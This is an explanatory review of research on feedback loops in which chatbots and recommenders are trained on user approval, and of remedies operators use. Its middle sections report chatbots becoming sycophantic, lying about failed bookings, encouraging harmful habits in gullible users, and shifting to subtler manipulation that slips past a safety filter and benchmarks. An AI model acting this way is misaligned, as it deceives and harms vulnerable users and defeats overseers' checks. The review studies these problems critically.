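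Suppose a user states a false belief and the chatbot agrees 20% of the time before training. If every agreeing reply scores 1 point higher than every correction and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and the chatbot then agrees 40% of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If corrections score 1 point higher instead and β is 1, agreement falls to 8%. The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher.

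Shapira and colleagues tested which replies reward models favour when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave agreement a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

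The paper also conjectures, but does not test, that ratings produce more sycophancy when they come from the person who wrote the prompt, since people may reward answers that match their own mistakes. If this is right, thumbs and hearts would be riskier than ratings by independent annotators, because they always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from three collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

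The results were different for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers to their own prompts, people preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to study diverse values, people preferred the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. This fits the conjecture, but the two collections also differ in their participants, instructions and subject matter.

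Most sycophancy may begin before chatbots are trained on ratings. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and then on preferences between answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage. By the end of the imitation stage, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. On a benchmark of personal advice, imitation raised their sycophancy scores from 41–53% to 75–84%. Across three models and three benchmarks, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

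This is good evidence against the common claim that preference training creates sycophancy, at least in these models. It is weaker evidence about live user approval, which the experiment did not include. Developers, including OpenAI, take some example answers from existing chatbots, so those answers might also pass on sycophancy from earlier preference training. A later training stage can still increase sycophancy, as the GPT-4o update did in a model that already had a settled personality.

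Sycophancy can also rise without retraining. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message, inappropriate agreement increased by 7 percentage points. This effect belongs to the control loop, and it lends some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory.

### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Training a chatbot for user approval with few other constraints can produce behaviour much worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In most settings, the same model also played the user and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples,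 updated the chatbot, and repeated this with new conversations.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
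| Politics | The user reveals a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models showed similar changes in versions with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every simulated user would reward bad behaviour. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tried mixed populations, in which some users were gullible and rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits and still gave everyone else sound advice.

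Training on user approval can teach a chatbot to treat gullible users differently, even when they are rare. Suppose 2% of users are gullible and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the rest rate them 2 and 8. With these invented ratings, encouraging everyone earns an average of 2.14, advising everyone properly earns 7.92, and encouraging only the gullible users while advising the rest earns 8.02. The last gain is tiny, but the chatbot has access to each user's background, so training can adjust its replies to gullible users without changing the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to distinguish between users in a similar way.

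A chatbot can learn to identify gullible users from cues that don't mention gullibility. In one variant, the only cue was that gullible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use it to tell them apart. In another, the conversations began identically, and the chatbot had to work out which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gullible users and, by mistake, with 20% of the others.

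### Safeguards that made the behaviour subtler

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, was also used to remove harmful conversations before each update. This often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter caught lies much more easily than discouraging remarks, so the remarks stayed in the data and continued to earn good ratings. Cursor's filter had a comparable side effect on Composer's tool calls.

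Ordinary tests can miss such behaviour. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were gullible scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, because the benchmark questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harm. Adding safety examples improved some benchmark scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour.

### How realistic is the simulation?

Several features of the experiments make these results more extreme than a developer should expect. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. A small language model simulated the gullible users, who may differ a good deal from real vulnerable people. Every conversation received a detailed rating, whereas real users rarely leave one.

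The scarcity of ratings matters less for larger services. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a million messages yield about 1,000 hearts. If 2% of those came from vulnerable users, the chatbot would have only about 20 of their hearts to learn from. With a billion messages, it would have about 20,000.

A bigger difference is that approval was the only reward in the main experiments, while Meta combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI also used several signals. Meta's live test produced cheerfulness and farewells, with a modest rise in safety violations. This is somewhat reassuring, but Meta published averages, which would hardly change if the chatbot mistreated one user in fifty.

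Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users, because the chatbot can learn to single them out. This shows that an operator cannot rely on most users being sensible, but not that real conversations contain cues as reliable as a favourite colour, or that manipulation would survive competing rewards. The researchers did not test the chatbots on real users, partly because deploying them would be unethical. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which chatbots trained on human feedback became better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

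### Chatbots with different audiences

Targeting changes how one chatbot treats different people, but user feedback could also make competing chatbots differ more from each other. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop in which people choose chatbots that suit their politics, the chatbots learn from their users, and the resulting differences influence people's next choices.

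The first step draws on a separate experiment with 1,884 people in the United States. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier.

For the second step, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback based on opinion surveys. One model in each pair had simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other had the reverse. The researchers then asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The paired Mistral-7B models chose different answers on 12% of the questions, the GPT-OSS-20B models on 21% and the Qwen2.5-1.5B models on 41%.

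Some of these differences may be random, because the team did not train pairs of copies on the same audience for comparison. However, the average difference matched the politics of the audiences in all five runs for every model. Gentler training greatly reduced disagreement, to 3.1% of questions for Qwen's copies and 3.8% for Mistral's. In a test with a smaller model, disagreement also fell, from 31.9% when the copies learned from separate audiences to 3.8% when both learned from the whole population.

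Nobody has observed the full loop, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated it with 5,000 users and four chatbots. Every user and chatbot has a position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Users tend to choose a chatbot close to their own position, and α measures how much closeness matters to them. A chatbot at position z, whose audience gives feedback with an average position of f, then moves to

z + η(f − z) − λz

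Here η is how strongly the chatbot responds to its audience, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back towards the centre. In the main simulation, α is 4, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. The four chatbots start with small random differences, which grow as their audiences separate.

A rough calculation from these equations shows when this happens. Suppose one chatbot is a small distance d to the right of the average chatbot. It attracts slightly more users from the right and fewer from the left, so its audience's average position is about 0.41αd to the right, where 0.41 is the average user's approximate distance from the centre. When α is 4, the audience is 1.6d to the right, further out than the chatbot itself, so learning from the audience pulls the chatbot outwards. When α is 2, the audience is 0.8d to the right, and learning pulls the chatbot back. With the developer's pull included,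 differences between chatbots grow when α is above about 2.9.

The result therefore depends on how much politics matters to people when they choose a chatbot, which the human experiment does not measure precisely. Törnberg and colleagues derive four values of α from the experiment, ranging from about 1 to 4, depending on the task and how far apart they assume the chatbots appear to users. Only the highest value, which the main simulation uses, is above the threshold of 2.9. Loyalty to a familiar chatbot, which the main simulation leaves out, would make divergence more likely. Törnberg and colleagues accept that realistic values fall on both sides of the threshold, and they do not predict that chatbots will diverge.

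The simulation also assumes that each chatbot learns mainly from its own users' political reactions and that its position fits on a single left–right scale. In practice, people choose chatbots for quality, price and convenience, and developers filter and balance the feedback they collect. The most important gap is in the last step of the loop, because nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences between the specially trained copies or switch because of them. The human experiment used existing chatbots, which differ in many ways besides politics.

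## Do chatbots change the people who rate them?

Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot more cheerful, and training on thumbs-up ratings probably helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic. Neither result required users to change. The feedback loop would be stronger if the chatbot's replies also changed its users, but the change would have to last and affect the requests or ratings used to train the next version.

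### Preference, lasting change and the training signal

Suppose people who compare a flattering reply with a frank one choose the flattering one 60% of the time. A developer who trains on their choices will get a more flattering chatbot, even if nobody's tastes change. The feedback loop is complete only if using that chatbot raises this share, perhaps to 65%, so that the next version learns from ratings that favour flattery more.

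A chatbot can also change people permanently without affecting its ratings. Someone who has become less willing to apologise to his brother may rate recipes and tax advice as before. Conversely, ratings can shift without any change in people's tastes, because different people have started using the chatbot or because users press "like" strategically.

The full loop matters more the further use shifts the ratings. Suppose each round of retraining sets the chatbot's rate of flattery equal to the share of comparisons that flattery wins, and that this share is 50% plus e times the current rate of flattery, where e measures how strongly use shifts the ratings. As in the cooking example, repeated retraining settles at 0.5/(1 − e). The chatbot then flatters people 50% of the time if e is 0, 56% if e is 0.1, and 83% if e is 0.4. A small e therefore adds little to the flattery that people's existing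 tastes would have produced.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people can be less willing to end a quarrel after a chatbot takes their side than after one criticises them. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts describing a conflict in which other users judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

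They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

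Participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table compares people who received support with people who received criticism.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies varied in warmth | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
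| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants with imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. The effects on judgement were much the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

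People also rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality, and rated their own likelihood of returning for similar advice about 13% higher. In the live chats, they described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, and someone who mistakes agreement for impartiality has no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

Cheng and colleagues provide good evidence that one conversation can affect people's judgement, and that people like the kind of reply that does so. But they measured both in the same session and did not ask participants again weeks later. They discuss how users' preferences could make later models more sycophantic, but did not train a model on the participants' ratings.

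### Was it the flattery or the criticism?

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. Without one, the effect is hard to interpret. Suppose people's willingness to repair a conflict would be 5 out of 7 if they had talked to nobody. A supportive chatbot might lower it to 4.5 while a critical one left it at 5, or the critical chatbot might raise it to 5.5 while the supportive one left it at 5. Both cases produce a half-point difference, about what Cheng and colleagues found in the live chats, but flattery changed people only in the first case.

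Two other findings suggest that criticism accounts for part of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blame differs from willingness to apologise.

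The other finding comes from *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, in which researchers instructed a chatbot to either strengthen or weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations meant to weaken views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen views had no detectable effect. However, Ibrahim and colleagues cite another study in which a single sycophantic conversation led people to more extreme political views, so the evidence on affirmation is mixed.

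### Picking up an AI system's bias

People can also absorb bias from an AI system that does not flatter them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was significantly larger than in interactions between people. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference to how people perceive AI systems and to the systems' tendency to exaggerate the biases they learn.

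A system can exaggerate a bias in the labels it learns from. Suppose people label a certain kind of ambiguous face "sad" 55% of the time. A classifier that has to give one answer and has no other information will make the fewest errors on those labels by answering "sad" every time. People who then see its answers may start to label these faces "sad" more often.

This is close to the full loop because the bias passes from people to a machine and back to people. To complete it, a developer would have to train the next classifier on labels from people whom the first one had influenced. The effect works through people's answers rather than their approval, so it may matter most where developers use people's judgements as training labels.

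### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Ibrahim and colleagues have come closest to testing the whole loop. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits.

At the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people who used the neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people.

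The difference in where people would seek advice appeared early and persisted throughout the three weeks, so it was more than a reaction to one pleasant conversation. The final survey came at the end of the three weeks, while participants were still using the chatbot, so it could not show whether the effect would last after they stopped.

If people acted on this inclination, they would bring the chatbot more personal problems, and its developer would have more such conversations to train on. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured what people said they were inclined to do, not what they later asked a chatbot they chose themselves.

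Participants' ratings of how understood they felt also rose over the weeks for both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, and rose faster for the sycophantic one. The chatbots' instructions had not changed, and the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. If a developer used this rating as a reward, the same chatbot would score higher in the third week than in the first, and the advantage of sycophancy would grow. But no other rating rose over time, including how helpful participants found each conversation, which is probably closer to what a thumbs-up measures. Participants may also have felt more understood because they had become better at explaining themselves.

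In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging chatbot tended to say it gave the most objective advice. A developer who asked "which would you rather talk to?" would therefore train a different chatbot from a developer who asked "which gave the most objective advice?", even with the same users.

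Many commercial chatbots do remember earlier conversations. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out that someone having their 500th exchange with one is responding to something their earlier messages helped to shape. The paper presents no new data, but it identifies a form of control feedback that the three-week experiment excluded by design.

### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

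In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their levels at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

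Conclusions about the type of chatbot are firmer because it was randomly assigned, and its effects were small. Among people with similar daily use, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But the voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so this comparison leaves out any effect the voices had by increasing use. For the neutral voice, the advantages disappeared or reversed among heavy users.

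People in the study by Fang and colleagues became slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

An operator that rewarded time spent with the chatbot would choose the engaging voice. Yet people who used that voice were less dependent on ChatGPT than people who typed for a similar length of time, so the more engaging design was not clearly more harmful. The experiment does not show whether four weeks of use changed how people would rate a reply, because Fang and colleagues studied well-being, not training data.

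### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence that ordinary chatbot use has little effect on opinions comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

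Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The rounded percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, since the ratio in standard deviations is about 11 to 1, but the difference is large on either measure.

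The covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised the policy, and most people probably have little reason to discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the same share of the 21 points lasted, about 8 points would remain, still far more than the covert chatbot achieved.

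Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, made a similar argument a week earlier. He accepts that AI systems now out-argue champion debaters in experiments, but finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world.

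This is a strong reason to doubt that chatbots are gradually changing their users' politics by stealth, but a weaker reason to dismiss the effects of flattery. Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that disagreed with its users on a topic they might never raise. By contrast, people bring up their own quarrels and worries unprompted, and over half of those who tried Ibrahim and colleagues' three chatbots chose the flattering one.

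### How users rate conversations that may weaken their judgement

Experiments with paid participants cannot show what people reward in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis led by Anthropic researchers, looked at conversations between the company's chatbot Claude and its users. They used other language models to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", which they divide into three kinds:

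- The conversation could distort the user's beliefs, for example when Claude confirms that strangers are conspiring against them.
- The user hands over a moral judgement, for example by asking Claude whether their partner is a bad person.
- The user hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a romantic message that Claude has written word for word.

Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

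Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Flagged conversations of all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice.

Users therefore seem to give low ratings to harm they recognise and high ratings to some harm they don't. The low ratings for regretted actions are less informative than they look, because those conversations were identified partly by expressions of regret. A user who regrets a message a week later may never return to change the rating.

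The higher ratings also do not prove that users liked the risky part of the conversation. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who asks for a finished message may give a high rating just because they got one.

Flagged conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A full feedback loop could have caused this rise if Claude's replies made people more willing to defer to it and their approval then trained later versions to encourage deference. The rise could also have occurred because different people began leaving ratings, users became more comfortable discussing personal problems, or new models behaved differently. Sharma and colleagues did not follow individual users across conversations, so they cannot separate these explanations.

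The researchers tested whether training would pass on users' apparent preference. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude generate 32 replies to each, and selected among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The rate of disempowering replies did not change much when they selected more strongly for high scores. This is better than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, and it shows that a bias in users' approval need not reach the next version unchanged. But this reward model would also have done little to correct the problem.

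### What it would take to observe the full loop

No study has observed all three parts of the loop together. Ibrahim and colleagues found changes that persisted over weeks of use, but did not train a new chatbot on the results. Sharma and colleagues had real ratings of the kind developers train on, but could not tell whether Claude had changed the people who gave them. Törnberg and colleagues trained chatbots on the ratings of different audiences, but the audiences were simulated.

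The missing measurement is e, the amount by which using a flattering chatbot changes people's later ratings of flattery. A researcher could randomly assign people to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot for several weeks, wait a month, and then ask both groups to choose between the same pairs of replies. If the people who had used the sycophantic chatbot chose flattery more often, that would show it had a lasting effect on their ratings. Training one copy of a model on each group's choices would then show whether the difference was large enough to affect the next version.

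The researcher would need about 4,100 people in each group, each making one choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 63% in the share who choose flattery. That is expensive for a university, but a large chatbot company could do it more cheaply because it already runs A/B tests and could later show both groups the same replies.

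## How can operators weaken the harmful loops?

Google has run similar experiments on how people react to search ads rather than flattery. Users who see bad ads can learn to ignore ads in general (*ads blindness*), while good ads can make users more willing to click (*ads sightedness*). Both forms of user adaptation affect what Google earns later, so the company had a commercial reason to measure them.

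### Measuring what users learn about ads

If Google shows a group of people more ads for three months, they will probably click more often because there is more to click, but they may also become less willing to click any particular ad. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the change in willingness is often much smaller than the effect of having more ads to click. The latter also varies with the season and with other updates to the system, so an ordinary A/B test cannot separate the two.

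Google's first solution was to add a period at the end of the test when both groups see the same ads. Any difference in clicks during that period must come from what people learned earlier. This method works but gives no results until the test is over.

The second solution gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, Google draws a new random sample of users who normally see the standard ads and shows them the extra ads for that day only. It compares them with people who have seen the extra ads for weeks. Both groups see the same kind of page on the same day, so a difference in clicks reflects their different past exposure to the extra ads.

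Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. A short test can mislead when people adapt this slowly. Suppose, for example, that extra ads raise clicks by 5% at once, but users' willingness to click falls by 8% × (1 − e^(−t/60)) after t days.

| Time since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Total clicks, compared with before |
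|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.9% | +4.1% |
| 54 days | 4.7% | No change |
| 90 days | 6.2% | −1.5% |
| Eventually | 8.0% | −3.4% |

A one-week A/B test would favour the extra ads however many people took part, because more participants reduce random error but do not speed up learning.

Google could not spend three months testing every idea, so Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measurements available quickly. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the 2015 research paper that their post summarises, reports that this effect depended mainly on the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. Google included the predictions in the metric it used to judge experiments. The model had few data points because each one required a whole study. The researchers also found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

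In 2011, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, although short-term tests might have suggested that more ads would raise revenue.

This remedy makes the reward account for longer-term effects without requiring an algorithm that plans ahead. It worked because annoyed users could reduce Google's income by ignoring its ads. A long-term revenue metric would favour changes in users that make them more profitable, as in the simulations of polarising recommenders. It also offers little protection against flattery that users enjoy and return for.

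### A cost for sending too many reminders

Oralytics is an app that reminds people at risk of dental disease to look after their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) describes the app's first trial, which enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each patient received an electric toothbrush with sensors. The algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each patient a prompt, and it updated its policy once a week using everyone's data.

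The obvious reward is good brushing. The team scored each session as the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. But the algorithm was based on a contextual bandit, which ignores how an action affects later situations. If every prompt helped slightly, a bandit would keep sending them until people stopped paying attention.

A planning algorithm could in principle learn to avoid this, but 140 decisions per person provide too little data. The designers therefore estimated the delayed harm themselves and subtracted it from the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, proposed these costs, based on a weighted average of roughly the past week:

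| Recent brushing score | Share of possible prompts recently sent | Cost of another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Above 111 | 50% or less | 0 |
| Above 111 | Over 50%, up to 80% | 100 |
| Above 111 | Over 80% | 200 |
| 111 or below | 80% or less | 0 |
| 111 or below | Over 80% | 100 |

These penalties are high. Someone who would score 111 without a prompt can gain at most 69 points from one, since the maximum is 180, so a penalty of 100 makes another prompt a bad choice however well it works. In practice, the algorithm doesn't follow this rule strictly, because it chooses partly at random and uses a simple linear model that can only approximate the thresholds.

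In simulations, the algorithm with no penalty produced the worst brushing in every version the team tried. However, the simulated patients became less responsive to prompts at exactly the thresholds used in the penalty. The result therefore shows that the penalty helps if the designers are right about when people tire of prompts, but it doesn't show whether they are right. The simulations used brushing records from an earlier study of 13 people, none of whom had received prompts.

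*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) confirms that the real trial used a reward with this penalty. Trella and colleagues found evidence that the algorithm learned something useful from it. For example, it learned that an evening prompt helped people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that a morning prompt did not help people who were already brushing well, had received more prompts and had used the app. Simulated reruns of the trial suggested that a third result, in which prompts appeared to work in another situation, was due to chance. The paper cannot show how much the penalty helped, because it leaves the effect on patients' brushing to a separate analysis and the trial had no version without the penalty.

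The follow-up paper, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a timing problem that no penalty could fix. Its 69 participants received a prompt in 34.3% of the half-day periods. When a period included both a prompt and brushing, the brushing came first 47.6% of the time. The app had scheduled prompts using the brushing times participants gave at the start, and never updated those times. The reward may therefore have credited many prompts with brushing that had already happened. A new randomised trial is testing a version that adjusts the timing to people's habits.

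The penalty shows how a designer can include a slowly developing harm in a reward that is measured quickly, provided someone knows roughly what the harm is. The dental researchers had good reason to worry about sending too many reminders. Setting a penalty for making a user slightly more dependent or partisan would be much harder. The preference-shift penalties and path-specific objectives discussed earlier are attempts to do this, but neither has comparable evidence from a live product.

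### Asking viewers what they think

Surveys let an operator reward something other than clicks without predicting every harm. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that appears at random while people watch short videos on Facebook. It has one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5.

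Few people see the survey, so Meta trained a small model to predict how they would answer for any video. Its inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as the chance that a user will like or share the video. The ranking formula then moves a video up if the model predicts a good match and down if it predicts a poor one. The survey model replaced a hand-written rule for guessing people's interests:

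| Measure | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Under the old rule, when Facebook identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user disagreed more than half the time. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%. Engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%.

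The improvement in ratings is partly circular, because the training rewarded videos likely to get high ratings on the same survey. The rise in engagement is separate evidence that people liked the new selection, or at least used it more, but it does not show that they were better off. A person who spends every evening on angry political videos could truthfully say they match her interests. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like the one shown, which is a better question for detecting content that people watch but would rather avoid.

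A second project from Meta shows how a company's goals can affect which survey question it uses. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large video platform. The first asked whether the video matched the user's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers tested how much each answer improved a model that predicted whether the user came back the next day. Adding the third answer raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%, while the other two made no significant difference. The researchers chose the third question for ranking.

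In a 14-day A/B test, the new ranking increased sessions per user by only 0.03%. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and use of the "Not interested" button fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not establish any longer-term value to users. Selecting survey questions by how well they predict return visits makes the survey a better predictor of engagement, but surveys are attractive mainly because they can measure something else. A question such as "Was this video worth your time?" may be better for users because it adds little to a prediction of whether they will return the next day.

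In both tests, surveys brought small benefits with no apparent drop in engagement, so they are an easy remedy for companies to adopt. Companies would need more commitment to act on a survey that favoured less viewing.

### Buttons that users can press

A "Not interested" button lets people object when they choose to, instead of waiting for a survey. For *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), the non-profit Mozilla collected data from 22,722 volunteers to test whether YouTube's buttons changed its recommendations. Volunteers pressed a button to reject a video, which sent YouTube a "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history" signal, depending on their group. The researchers then compared later recommendations with those of a control group.

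All four signals reduced unwanted recommendations only slightly, and people still saw many of them. Mozilla concluded that the controls were not very effective at doing what people might expect. A button can therefore be part of the control loop but have little influence on the policy. One press can be outweighed by a long viewing history, which includes videos the person regretted watching.

YouTube has changed its controls since 2022. It is removing the dislike button from Shorts, its feed of short videos, and will rely on "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel" to adjust people's feeds. Mozilla found both of these controls weak, so it matters whether YouTube has strengthened them. Google's *Manage your recommendations & search results* explains that, on some devices, people who press "Not interested" can also give a reason, such as having already watched the video or not liking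 it. The distinction is useful because someone who has already seen a video may still want more like it.

Other new controls let people describe what they want. YouTube has tested a feature called "Your custom feed" on some users, and Android Authority reports that it lets them tell an AI chatbot what they want to see more or less of. Instagram now shows users the topics its algorithm has inferred they like and lets them add or remove some, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. A list of topics at least reveals some of the system's inferences. But finding out how much any of these controls affects the feed would take a new experiment like Mozilla's, and people who never open the settings won't benefit from them.

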